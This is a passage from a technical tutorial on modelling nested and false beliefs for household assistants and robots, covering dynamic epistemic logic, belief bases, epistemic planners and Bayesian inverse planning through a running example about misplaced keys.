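| e2 | nothing | e2 | e2 |

The product update then works as follows:

1. Pair each world w with each event e whose precondition is true in w. Each pair (w, e) is a world of the new model.
2. Give the new world the facts of w, changed as the postcondition of e requires.
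3. Draw an arrow for an agent from (w, e) to (v, f) if that agent has an arrow from w to v and an arrow from e to f.
4. Take the pair of the actual world and the actual event as the new actual world.

Before the move, the model has one world, w0, where the keys are in the drawer and each agent has a loop. Neither event has a real precondition, so step 1 produces two pairs. In (w0, e1) the keys are in the bowl, and in (w0, e2) they are still in the drawer. The assistant has loops at w0 and e1, so it has a loop at (w0, e1). Ana has a loop at w0 and an arrow from e1 to e2, so she has an arrow from (w0, e1) to (w0, e2). Both agents have loops at (w0, e2). The result is the two-world model drawn above, with (w0, e1) as w1 and (w0, e2) as w2.

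The event model can also represent doubt. If Ana knew that the assistant often tidied up while she was out, she would consider both events possible. After the update, she would have arrows to both worlds, meaning that she would not be sure where her keys were.

### Ana watches from the doorway

Now suppose that Ana watched the move through the doorway and the assistant did not notice her. The event model needs a third event, because the assistant is now wrong about what kind of event is taking place:

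| Event | What changes | The assistant thinks it is | Ana thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| e0 (actual): a move that Ana sees | the keys go to the bowl | e1 | e0 |
| e1: a move that Ana does not see | the keys go to the bowl | e1 | e2 |
| e2 | nothing | e2 | e2 |

The starting model again has one world, so the update produces one new world for each event:

```
v0: bowl (actual)  --- Assistant --->  v1: bowl  --- Ana --->  v2: drawer

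loop at v0: Ana
loop at v1: Assistant
loop at v2: Ana, Assistant
```

Ana's loop at v0 makes B_Ana b true, so she knows that the keys are in the bowl. B_Asst B_Ana d is also true, because the assistant's arrow leads from v0 to v1 and Ana's arrow leads from v1 to v2, where the keys are in the drawer. The assistant therefore wrongly believes that Ana has a false belief. Ana knows about this mistake, because B_Ana B_Asst B_Ana d is true too.

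The keys are in the same place in worlds v0 and v1, which differ only in what Ana believes. The BDI extensions could not represent this difference.

The assistant could not build this model, which describes the situation from outside, because it doesn't know that Ana is watching. It takes v1 to be the actual world, so it would use the same two-world model as before and expect her to go to the drawer. If it had noticed that the door was open, it could keep both v0 and v1 as candidates for the actual world. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) uses this method to represent an observer who is unsure of the facts or of other people's beliefs. A sentence then counts as true only if it is true in every candidate, so the assistant would conclude neither that Ana is right about the keys nor that she is wrong.

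### Making the story fit the logic

Bolander used dynamic epistemic logic to formalise the false-belief tasks of developmental psychology. In one task, which has the same plot as Maxi's story, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room. Bolander's first attempt uses an event model like the one for the unseen move, and it correctly implies that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

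The same formalisation gives the wrong answer when Sally never leaves the room. The arrows of the event model encode that she misses the move, so after the update she still believes the marble is in the basket, even though she watched Anne take it out. Whoever formalises the story also has to work out in advance who will notice each action. Bolander objects to this because the step in the story is just "Anne moves the marble", and an agent should be able to translate that directly.

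He solves this by recording who is watching whom as facts in each world, and making the arrows in the event model depend on those facts. In Ana's home, one such fact would be "Ana sees the assistant". When the assistant moves the keys, Ana's arrow from e1 loops back to e1 if she sees the assistant, and leads to e2 if she does not. The same two events now cover the cases where Ana is in the room, is away, or is watching from the doorway. In the doorway case, Ana sees the assistant in the actual world of the starting model, but the assistant's arrow leads to a world where she does not. The update then gives the same three worlds as before, ignoring any that can't be reached from the actual world by following arrows.

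The change also makes the event models smaller. With n agents, Bolander's general model of a physical action has two events, while a standard event model would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, or 17 for five agents. He wanted the approach to have no fixed limit on the order of belief, and he wanted each step of a story to correspond to one action in the logic.

### A robot that tracks beliefs

Dissing and Bolander (2020) implemented this version of the logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. Two depth cameras beside the robot tracked faces, body poses and markers on the cubes and boxes. If a person's hand came close enough to a cube, the robot recorded that the person had picked it up. If the cube then disappeared at the opening of a box, the robot recorded that the person had put it inside.

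For each action, the robot makes two copies of its current model. It leaves the first unchanged to represent the view of people who missed the action, and changes the facts in the second to represent the view of those who saw it. For each person who missed the action, the robot adds arrows from the second copy to the first. To answer "Where does A believe the red cube is?", the robot looks for the box that makes "A believes the red cube is in this box" true.

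Fifty people who did not know the robot took part in 25 first-order tests, and the robot correctly identified their false beliefs in all 25. But in most of the tests it missed at least one action and the participant had to repeat it, usually because moving a cube quickly had blurred the camera image. The perfect score therefore reflects the robot's reasoning once it had perceived every action, whereas a household assistant that missed Ana moving her keys could not ask her to do it again more slowly.

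Dissing and Bolander also designed a new second-order test on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot:

1. A, B and C are in the room, and the red cube is in box 1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves the cube back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B are both right that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly using a model with only four worlds, and nobody had programmed it for this story.

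To simplify the tracking, the robot assumes that everyone it can see also sees everyone else, and that they all notice who comes and goes. The logic can represent Ana watching secretly from the doorway, but the robot can't under this assumption. Dissing and Bolander also assume that the robot has no false beliefs of its own, but it would have one if Ana were watching secretly.

When someone reaches for a box, the robot can use its model to check whether they wrongly believe that some cube is inside. If so, it tells them where that cube is now, in case they are looking for it. When Ana reached for the drawer, such a robot would have told her that her keys were in the bowl. It would have said the same if she only wanted her charger, because it cannot judge whether she is more likely to want the keys or the charger.

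### People who do not notice what is in front of them

Bolander's logic assumes that people notice every action of anyone they are watching. But Ana might be in the room, looking at the assistant, and still miss the move because she is absorbed in a phone call. The logic would wrongly represent her as having noticed it, and so would the robots that keep a separate store for each person.

*Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) adds statements about which facts each agent is paying attention to. It starts from a well-known experiment in which people count basketball passes in a video while somebody in a gorilla costume walks through the scene. About half the viewers miss the gorilla, and many of them are surprised to learn this because they believed they would notice such a thing.

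When several facts come to light at once, an agent in this logic learns only the ones they are attending to. In the simpler version of the model, their other beliefs do not change. Someone who had no opinion about gorillas before the video would still have none afterwards. But people who miss something often conclude that it did not happen, so a second version gives each agent a default for each fact. A viewer whose default is "no gorilla" comes to believe that there was none.

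Belardinelli and Bolander apply this to a rescue team. A doctor is treating a victim, with a robot ready to assist, when fire breaks out. The doctor is concentrating on the victim and does not notice the fire. She assumes by default that there is no fire, so after the update she believes there is none. The robot believes that she believes this, so it should warn her. Without the default, the model would represent only that she has learned nothing about a fire.

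The example is worked out on paper, and the hard part for a real robot would be finding out what the doctor is attending to. Every agent's defaults are also common knowledge in the model, so the robot knows in advance what the doctor will assume about anything she misses.

*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) lets agents attend to any sentence, including sentences about other agents' beliefs or attention. The logic can then represent a hiring committee member who listens to what one candidate says about a topic but not to what another says about it. Earlier event models grew exponentially with the number of agents and the number of facts revealed. Putting conditions on the models' edges, as Bolander had done before, allows exponentially smaller models.

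### Planning with other people's beliefs

An assistant must also choose what to do, and its choice can affect what people believe. Planning programs look for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In epistemic planning, which Bolander (2017) explains step by step from ordinary planning, the states are Kripke models and the actions are event models, so the goal can be a belief, such as Ana believing that her keys are in the bowl. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, 2021) uses epistemic planning to let a robot coordinate with people by reasoning from their perspective.

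Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, built a planner for a robot whose human partner comes and goes. In their example, the two must sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, using a different box for each table's cubes, but either box can go with either table. While the person is away fetching a white cube from the other table, the robot puts the red cube from the main table into box 1.

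The planner predicts what the person will think has happened. The robot might have left the red cube on the table, be holding it, or have put it in either box, so there are four possible worlds. When the person returns, they can see that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so the planner removes those two worlds. If the boxes are transparent, only the actual world remains. If they are opaque, the person still doesn't know which box is free for the white cube.

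The robot can then tell the person or wait for them to ask. If there is another cube on the main table, the robot can put that one into box 1 while the person is watching, which shows them where the red cube must be. It can also postpone an action until the person is there to see it. In Ana's home, the assistant could wait for her to return before moving her keys, so she would never have a false belief about them.

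The planner keeps models of the robot, of the person, and of what the person thinks the robot believes and will do. An earlier planner from the same laboratory assumed that the person would keep their outdated belief, so the robot spoke as soon as the person returned.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the planner on nine small problems, six with cubes and three about cooking dinner. Planning took from about 9 seconds to about three and a half hours, although no state contained more than 14 worlds. The time depended heavily on the maximum number of actions the robot could take while the person was away. In one problem with three cubes and two opaque boxes, raising this limit from two to four increased the planning time from 16 minutes to three and a half hours. If the robot has m choices at each step and can take up to K steps alone, the number of states to explore grows roughly as mᴷ.

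The planner runs before the task begins, so the robot does not have to pause for hours while somebody waits. But these problems were tiny, and Ana will not say beforehand when she will leave the room. Shekhar and colleagues had tried an earlier version of their framework with users but had not yet reported a user study of this one.

### The cost of tracking and planning

If every event model has two events, each action can double the number of worlds, so twenty actions could turn one world into more than a million (2²⁰). A program can delete any world that can't be reached from the actual world by following arrows, and this often removes most of them. If the assistant moves the keys a second time while Ana is out, the update produces four worlds, but only the actual world and the one where the keys never left the drawer are reachable. The model still grows when people see different parts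 of what happens, or when they consider several events possible.

Van de Pol and colleagues analysed how hard it is to track beliefs in general. In their problem, a computer is given a starting model, a sequence of event models and a sentence, and must determine whether the sentence is true after the events. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The problem is still PSPACE-complete when the models satisfy the stricter conditions of S5 and have a single actual world.

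Van de Pol and colleagues showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for sentences with only one belief operator, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The only combination of limits they found that makes it manageable is a small number of events in each event model and a small number of actions. With at most e events in each of u actions, the time grows as eᵘ multiplied by a modest function of the problem's size. For an assistant that works in a home all day, the length of the history may therefore matter more than how deeply the beliefs are nested. These are worst-case results, however, and the stories psychologists use are short, with at most four events per action in Bolander's formalisations.

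Planning is harder still, because the program must search through possible sequences of actions instead of following one that has already happened. General multi-agent epistemic planning is undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine whether a plan exists for every starting model, set of actions and goal. Some restricted versions are decidable, but they typically rule out actions that make anyone less certain, which excludes most false-belief stories.

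As Fabiano notes, most planners that search through states containing beliefs about beliefs impose restrictions, such as a fixed limit on nesting. Some can then convert the problem into ordinary planning. Others require the programmer to write out how each action changes everybody's beliefs, and it is easy to leave something out. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (Gattinger, 2019) takes another approach and describes the possible worlds with a formula instead of listing them, using the story of Sally and Anne as its example.

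Another problem arises when the assistant tells Ana the truth. If the update treats "the keys are in the bowl" as a truthful announcement, it deletes the only world she considered possible. With no arrows left, she counts as believing everything, including contradictions. The usual repair is to rank worlds by plausibility.

### Agents who believe every consequence

The most common philosophical objection to epistemic logic concerns axiom K. Suppose Ana believes that her bus reaches the station at 9:10, that her train leaves at 9:00 and that nobody can catch a train that has already left. In the logic, she also believes that she will miss the train. Logicians call this property, believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, logical omniscience. A real person might hold all three beliefs without drawing the conclusion. An assistant that used the logic would see no reason to warn her,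 because it would conclude that she already knew.

Agents in the logic also draw every conclusion about what others believe, at every order, while most of the five- and six-year-olds tested with the chocolate story could not reason at the second order. Belardinelli and Bolander repeat a warning by the logician Rineke Verbrugge that a robot in a rescue team could be dangerous if it overestimated how well its human colleagues reason.

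Van de Pol and colleagues accept that KD45 describes an idealised kind of belief, but consider it plausible enough for their purposes. The idealisation is reasonable for Ana's keys, since she needs no long chain of inference to go where she last saw them, but it is less convincing for her train.

Bolander replies that he wants a system that an artificial agent can reason with, not a theory of how people reason. But the assistant uses the system's conclusions to predict a person, so it must still account for the inferences that person will fail to make. The attention models do not solve this either, because the people in them notice only some things but still believe every consequence of what they have noticed.

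Some researchers have changed the logic. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether epistemic logic can model the reasoning of real agents, and formalises the false-belief tasks in an alternative framework intended to fit the findings of cognitive science more closely. Others keep the Kripke model but interpret B_a as implicit belief, which covers everything that follows from what a person has in mind, and list the person's explicit beliefs separately. Ana's list of explicit beliefs would include her three beliefs about the bus and the train but not the conclusion that she will miss the train, so the assistant would have a reason to tell her.

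## Can nested beliefs be kept without listing every possible world?

A Kripke model needs a separate world for every combination of facts and beliefs that somebody considers possible, and each action can double the number of worlds. To avoid storing the worlds, an assistant can keep lists of beliefs and compute the worlds from them, or it can allow only simple sentences about belief, which an ordinary planning program can handle. It can also work out what people believe from a record of what they have seen.

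### Computing the worlds from lists of beliefs

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from explicit beliefs, the ones written in an agent's store. A multi-agent belief base has the form

(Base₁, …, Baseₙ, V),

where Baseᵢ is the set of agent i's explicit beliefs and V is the set of simple statements that are true in the actual world. The bases resemble the belief stores of BDI agents, except that an entry can be about another agent's base. The sentence E_a α means "agent a explicitly believes that α", and it is true if α is in a's base. Since α can itself contain E, entries can have any order, and "not", "and" and "or" can combine them.

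Let d stand for "the keys are in the drawer", b for "the keys are in the bowl" and c for "the charger is in the drawer". After the assistant has moved the keys unseen, the belief base is:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| V (the facts) | b, c |
| Ana's base | d, c |
| The assistant's base | b, c, E_Ana d, E_Ana c |

The nested entry E_Ana d records that Ana thinks the keys are in the drawer. If the assistant also believes that Ana thinks the assistant shares her view, its base needs one more entry, E_Ana E_Asst d.

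In this logic, a possible world consists of a set of facts and a belief base for every agent. An agent considers a world possible if every entry in the agent's actual base is true there. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Lorini also allows a common ground, which is information that everybody shares and that rules out some worlds for all agents. In Ana's home, it might include the rule that the keys can't be in two places at once.

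The assistant can now work out whether Ana believes that the keys are not in the bowl, although nobody's base contains that sentence:

1. It considers only worlds where b and c are true and Ana's base contains d and c.
2. In each of these, it looks at the worlds that Ana would consider possible. Her base contains d, so the keys are in the drawer in all of them.
3. The common ground rules out any world where the keys are also in the bowl.

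The assistant therefore implicitly believes that Ana implicitly believes that the keys are not in the bowl.

A belief base can also represent that Ana knows where the keys are when the assistant does not. The assistant's base needs only one entry, "(d and E_Ana d) or (b and E_Ana b)". If the assistant later finds the keys in the bowl, it adds b. The common ground then rules out d, so the assistant can conclude that Ana believes b.

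The distinction between explicit and implicit belief only partly helps with Ana's train. The assistant's base might record her three explicit beliefs about the bus and the train, but in some of the worlds the assistant considers possible, she will still have concluded that she will miss the train. To be sure that she has overlooked this, the assistant needs a further entry, "not E_Ana (she will miss the train)", and the logic does not specify how the assistant could learn this.

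### Why Lorini proposes belief bases for robots

Lorini argues that belief bases, which record beliefs explicitly, make robots and conversational agents easier to design. A programmer can write a belief base directly, whereas a Kripke model specifies which worlds an agent considers possible without explaining where they come from. Lorini and Romero (2019) add in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* that a robot can use belief bases to represent both what a person has in mind and what the person could infer from it.

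Lorini and Romero also describe actions that change the bases. Each action has a list of who sees whom. If an agent makes a statement p true, everyone who sees the agent adds p to their base. Anyone who also sees that Ana is watching adds E_Ana p, and the same rule applies to more deeply nested beliefs.

Suppose Ana secretly watches from the doorway while the assistant moves the keys. Both see the move, so b goes into both bases. Ana sees that the assistant knows what it is doing, so her base also gains E_Asst b. The assistant doesn't see her watching, so its base does not gain E_Ana b. The action adds three entries, whereas dynamic epistemic logic would have to copy worlds.

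However, these actions only add entries. Ana's base already contains d, so when she sees the keys leave the drawer, her base will contain both d and "not d". No world makes both true, so she then implicitly believes everything. The assistant's base has the same problem if the assistant previously recorded that the keys were in the drawer. Lorini and Romero acknowledge that additions can make a base inconsistent and leave the repair, a form of belief revision, to future work.

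Their worked example avoids the difficulty. A robot moves a black ball between two boxes while a human watches, then moves a grey ball after she steps away. The human starts with no beliefs about either ball, so she has no earlier belief to be contradicted. Although the example is based on the story of Sally and Anne, the human ends up with no belief about the grey ball instead of a false one.

### What it costs to compute the worlds

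Lorini proved that the logic is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether a given sentence could be true. This problem is PSPACE-complete. Lorini and Romero's procedure breaks the sentence into parts and searches for contradictions, keeping only one line of reasoning in memory at a time. They proved that the actions they define do not make the problem any harder. The same problem for full dynamic epistemic logic is NEXPTIME-complete, which is thought to be much harder.

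Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, proved that belief bases and Kripke models validate the same sentences when those sentences mention only implicit belief. These Kripke models need not satisfy axioms 4 and 5, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it.

Checking whether a sentence is true in a given situation takes polynomial time with a Kripke model but is PSPACE-hard with a belief base that represents all the worlds its language allows. The difference arises mostly because running time is measured against the size of the input. A Kripke model lists every world, so it may be enormous before the check begins, while a belief base of a few lines can represent the same number of worlds.

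de Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing*, wrote a program to do this check and tested it on a story about a hiring committee. Each member votes for one candidate and may not vote for a co-author. The members see which candidates got through, but not one another's votes. The program had to check exactly what each member could work out. In a committee of three, one member can deduce every vote, while the other two can't tell whom that member chose.

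The program translates the question into a formula instead of listing the possible worlds. For a committee of ten there were 2⁸⁹⁴⁰ worlds, and it answered in a quarter of a second. A simple version that went through the worlds failed to solve any case within ten minutes. But when one member's base also included beliefs about another member's base, and the question was about nested beliefs, the program's time rose from 0.08 seconds for three members to 91 seconds for eight, and it could not solve the case for nine. The sentence being checked was true only for the committee of three. Such a sentence is easier to disprove than to prove, because one counterexample is enough, so a true sentence about a large committee might take longer.

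The committee program can also check whether a sentence describes everything an agent believes. In the second version of the story, one member knows that a colleague has reached certain conclusions, but doesn't know that these are the only ones. The assistant is in the same position when it can't tell whether Ana has realised that she will miss her train.

### Turning nested beliefs into planning variables

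An assistant must also plan, and planning programs work best with variables that are either true or false, such as whether a door is open. The planner RP-MEP, by Christian Muise and colleagues, turns beliefs into such variables. Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) used it to control a robot in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, and the paper's technical appendix describes the format.

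The planner accepts only restricted modal literals. A literal of this kind is a simple statement with any number of "agent a believes that" and "not" in front of it:

φ ::= p | B_a φ | not φ.

A set of these literals is a proper epistemic knowledge base. It can contain "Ana believes d", "Ana believes that the assistant believes d" and "Ana does not believe b", but not "Ana believes that d or b". It also leaves out "and", which isn't needed because believing "d and c" amounts to believing each of them.

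The programmer also sets a maximum order, which makes the number of literals finite, and RP-MEP creates a variable for each one. RP-MEP plans from the assistant's point of view, so every literal implicitly begins with "the assistant believes that". The assistant's belief that Ana thinks the keys are in the drawer becomes a variable such as `ana_believes_keys_in_drawer`.

An ordinary planner treats this variable like the one for the open door and knows nothing about belief. RP-MEP therefore has to build the logic of belief into the actions:

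- **Consistency.** If the assistant tells Ana that the keys are in the bowl, the action makes "Ana believes b" true and also makes "Ana believes not b" false.
- **Awareness.** Each action has a condition for noticing it, such as being in the kitchen. When the assistant moves the keys, the action also changes the beliefs of everyone who meets the condition. If Ana is out, the variables for her beliefs stay as they are.
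- **Uncertain effects.** Suppose the assistant presses the start button on a robot vacuum cleaner, which will leave its dock only if it is charged. If the assistant doesn't know whether it is charged, the action removes the belief that the vacuum is at its dock without adding the belief that it has left.

The variables multiply quickly. With P simple statements, there are 2P literals that mention no beliefs, because each statement can have a "not". Each further order puts "a believes" or "a does not believe" in front, which multiplies the number by 2n if there are n agents. Up to order k, the total is

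2P × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵏ).

For Ana's keys and charger, each in the drawer or the bowl, P is 4. The numbers of variables are then:

| Maximum order | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 56 | 88 |
| 2 | 344 | 888 |
| 3 | 2,072 | 8,888 |

Some of these are redundant, such as "Ana believes that Ana believes d", but the total still grows exponentially with the order. Adding objects to the home increases the total much more slowly, because it is proportional to P.

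Limiting how deeply beliefs can nest makes epistemic planning decidable. Allowing only preconditions about facts, not beliefs, also makes it decidable, but the time required can still grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, according to *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2019).

Without "or", though, the assistant cannot record "Ana believes d or Ana believes b", so it can't represent that Ana knows where the keys are when the assistant itself doesn't know. It also cannot record that the keys are in either the drawer or the bowl. If it believes neither d nor b and then finds the drawer empty, it has no basis in its knowledge base for trying the bowl.

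### A robot that checks whether a person's plan will work

Shvo and colleagues' robot, a Pepper like the one Dissing and Bolander used, repeats the following steps:

1. A neural network estimates where each person is and which way they are facing. From changes in these, the robot detects seven kinds of event: picking something up, putting it down, opening or closing a cabinet, entering or leaving the room, and turning to look elsewhere.
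2. RP-MEP updates the robot's beliefs, including its beliefs about what each person believes.
3. The robot infers the person's goal and the plan they are probably following, given their beliefs.
4. It works out a plan that would achieve the same goal given its own beliefs.
5. It checks whether it and the person disagree about whether either plan will work. If they do, it looks for the cheapest way to remove the disagreement.
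6. It speaks or acts.

In the kitchen scenario, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves. Bob moves the bowl to cabinet 2 and also leaves. When Alice returns and takes a can of soup from cabinet 3, the robot infers that she is making soup rather than coffee, since taking the can would have been a wasted step if she were making coffee. The robot predicts that she will look for the bowl in cabinet 1, so it tells her: "If you're looking for Bowl1, it's in Cabinet2, not in Cabinet1." It has to say both where the bowl is and where it isn't because, in the planner, learning that the bowl is in one cabinet doesn't cancel the belief that it is in another.

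The method for removing disagreements comes from Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith's *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*. For a plan π and a goal G, the robot must reach a state where both it and the person believe that π achieves G, or both believe that it does not. Taken literally, this allows an absurd solution in which the robot tells Alice that the bowl isn't in cabinet 1 and then hides it somewhere else, so that neither plan works and both of them know it. Shvo and colleagues therefore also require that there be at least one plan that both believe will work.

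This is a better test of when to speak than the one Dissing and Bolander's robot used, because it takes the person's goal into account. Shvo and colleagues' robot would say nothing if Ana wanted only her charger, because her plan to take it from the drawer would work. But the robot acts on a single presumed goal. When Ana walks to the drawer, fetching the keys and fetching the charger seem to her to take equal effort, so comparing the effort of the two plans gives the robot no reason to prefer either goal.

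### How people rated the robot

Shvo and colleagues showed participants videos of the robot in three scenarios. One was the kitchen, with a bag of chips in place of the soup because of the limits of the robot's perception. The others were:

- **The charger.** Alice plugs in her phone, unplugs it to take a call and sits down with her back to the charger. Bob comes in and takes the charger away. The robot infers that Alice has not seen this and fetches a spare one from the bedroom.
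- **The corridor.** Bob is about to tell Alice a secret about Eve's birthday party. Eve has said goodbye, but she is standing just outside the open door, where only the robot can see her. The robot closes the door.

In the corridor scenario, Bob's goal is about beliefs, since he wants Alice to learn the secret and Eve not to. The researchers gave the robot this goal because it could not infer the goal from what Bob said.

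The participants saw either this robot or a comparison version labelled "ToM-Def". The published rank statistics imply that 39 participants saw the robot with theory of mind and 41 saw the other. They rated how well the robot recognised, predicted and adapted to people's thoughts, and how helpful it was, using a four-question scale for each. The robot with theory of mind scored higher on all four scales in all three scenarios (p < .001 each time). The same statistics imply that a randomly chosen participant who saw the robot with theory of mind would rate it higher than a randomly chosen participant from the other group rated theirs in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the scale and scenario, with ties counted as half.

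The ratings show that people value this kind of help when they see it, but are weak evidence that the robot could provide it in a real home. Shvo and colleagues programmed the robot's arm movements in advance, put the charger in its hand and closed the door themselves. The rules for detecting events were also specific to each scenario. For example, standing close enough to the charger counted as picking it up.

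An experiment in which people worked with a robot in person was less encouraging. In *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025), 98 participants solved a task with a robot that either corrected their false beliefs or complied with their mistaken instructions. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot or how warm and competent they found it, and many participants remained reluctant to rely on what it told them. Someone watching a video can see that Alice is wrong about the bowl, but a person who holds a false belief may think the robot is wrong.

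Shvo and colleagues also measured helpfulness in simulation by comparing the cost of the person's plan with and without the robot. A simulated person whose plan failed had to search one place after another. In the corridor problems, helpfulness was infinite by this measure because no action can achieve the goal once the wrong person has heard the secret. In one condition, the robot had false beliefs of its own, so its advice could send the person to the wrong place and prolong the search.

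In the simple scenarios, inferring the goal took less than 1.5 seconds and finding a way to help took less than 2.5 seconds. In two larger logistics problems, finding a way to help took up to five minutes. Earlier tests of the method sometimes ran out of memory when beliefs were deeply nested. The kitchen example used a maximum order of one. That is enough for most of what an assistant would do for Ana, but not when she watches from the doorway and knows that the assistant thinks she is mistaken.

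### Working out beliefs from what people have seen

RP-MEP stores a variable for every nested belief that might matter. Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky instead use perspective functions to compute a nested belief only when the planner needs it. A state s gives each variable a value, such as keys = bowl or Ana = hall, and the function f_Ana(s) returns the part of s that Ana can see. A programmer can write this function as ordinary code, for example by checking whether an object is inside a cone in front of her, as Breazeal's group did for Leonardo.

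To find out what the assistant can see of what Ana sees, the planner applies one function to the result of the other:

f_Ana(f_Asst(s)).

Each further order of belief needs one more function call and no additional variables. Each function must return only what is in the state it is given, and applying it twice must give the same result as applying it once.

In this form, the method represents only knowledge, because whatever people see is true. To represent false beliefs, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky apply the functions to the whole history of states. They call the result a justified perspective. For each variable, the planner finds the last moment when the person saw it and assumes that the person still believes the value it had then. In Ana's case:

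| Moment | Where the keys are | Can Ana see them? | Where Ana thinks they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Ana looks into the open drawer | drawer | yes | drawer |
| 1. Ana leaves | drawer | no | drawer |
| 2. The assistant moves the keys | bowl | no | drawer |
| 3. Ana returns | bowl | no | drawer |

If Ana watches from the doorway at moment 2, she last saw the keys then, so she believes they are in the bowl. To find out what the assistant thinks she believes, the planner first builds the assistant's version of the history. The assistant last saw Ana leaving, so in its version she is still away at moment 2. The planner then applies Ana's function to that version and gets the drawer, so the assistant wrongly thinks she has a false belief.

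The result depends on how the programmer chooses the variables. Suppose a single variable holds the location of the keys, and Ana last saw them in the drawer. When she opens the drawer and finds it empty, she still can't see the keys, so under the basic rule she would go on believing they are there. With a separate yes-or-no variable for each place, she would see that "keys in drawer" is false, but the method would not predict where she looks next.

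A perspective also contains either a definite value for a variable or no value, so it can't represent that the keys are in the drawer or the bowl. If Ana puts the keys away while the assistant is in another room, their new location is missing from the assistant's history. Ana's function can only select from what is in that history, so the assistant can't work out that she knows where they are.

### Choosing between the three

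| Representation | Order of belief | Can it represent that Ana knows where the keys are when the assistant does not? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bases | any | yes, with one entry | answering a question can take exponential time in the worst case |
| Proper epistemic knowledge bases | up to a fixed limit | no | the number of variables grows exponentially with the limit |
| Perspective functions | any | no | the assistant must keep a history, and a programmer must define what each person can perceive |

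A proper epistemic knowledge base limited to first-order beliefs is the most practical of these for an assistant that fetches things and answers questions in a small household. It works with existing planners and has already run on a robot. Perspective functions fit better if the assistant needs deeper nesting and people's beliefs come mainly from what they see. If Ben tells Ana over the phone where the keys are, a programmer has to treat her hearing this as a way of seeing the keys' location. Belief bases suit an assistant that must reason about who knows what, such as one that decides whom to ask, but someone would first have to add a way to remove old entries when the world changes.

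None of the three representations lets the assistant record a credence, such as a 0.3 probability that Ana is wrong about the keys.

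## How can an assistant infer uncertain beliefs and goals from what a person does?

An assistant using Bayesian theory of mind represents Ana's beliefs as credences and infers them from her actions as well as from what she has seen. It relies on inverse planning to infer her goals and beliefs, working out which ones would have led a planning agent to act as she did.

### A model of the person, run in reverse

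The assistant needs a model of how a person comes to act. Baker and colleagues used a POMDP for this, with the person as the decision-maker. At each step, the person does four things:

1. **Perceive.** They see whatever is in their line of sight.
2. **Form credences.** They combine what they see with what they believed before, using Bayes' rule.
3. **Plan.** They work out which actions should achieve their goal at the lowest cost if their credences are right.
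4. **Act.** They usually take the best of these actions, but sometimes take a worse one.

The observer sees only the action and works backwards. Let s be the state of the world, o what the person perceives, b₀ and b₁ their credences before and after perceiving it, g their goal and a their action. Then

P(g, b₀, b₁, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, g, s).

The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because it leaves out the division by the total over all hypotheses. The last factor is the probability the observer gave the hypothesis before the person moved. The other three are the probabilities of acting, of changing one's credences and of perceiving in the way the hypothesis requires. For a longer stretch of behaviour, the observer repeats the calculation, starting each time from the previous result.

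If only the goal and the person's current belief b matter, the formula shortens to

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(g, b).

The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each pair of a goal and a belief.

The usual rule for P(a | b, g) allows for imperfect choices:

P(a | b, g) = exp(β Q(a; b, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′; b, g)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the person could take. Q is the benefit minus the cost that the person expects from an action, given their own credences. The number β sets how reliably they choose the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. If β is 1 and Ana expects the drawer to be worth 2.2 units more than the bowl, she goes to the drawer with a probability of 0.9. Researchers call this the softmax or Boltzmann rule. Because it measures Q by Ana's beliefs, walking to a drawer that she wrongly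 thinks contains her keys is a good choice under this rule, not a slip.

### Ana's walk to the drawer

Suppose the assistant thinks that Ana is equally likely to want the keys or the charger. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to her still thinking the keys are in the drawer and 0.2 to her knowing about the bowl, perhaps because she glanced back as she left. She has a 0.9 probability of walking to the place where she expects to find what she wants, and a 0.1 probability of walking to the other place. She then walks to the drawer.

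| Ana wants | She thinks the keys are in | Credence before | Probability of the walk | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the charger | the drawer | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| the charger | the bowl | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| the keys | the drawer | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| the keys | the bowl | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.82. The assistant's credence that she wants the charger is now 0.45/0.82, or about 0.55, so the assistant has learned little about her goal from the walk. It has learned slightly more about her belief, since its credence that she is wrong about the keys has risen from 0.80 to 0.88.

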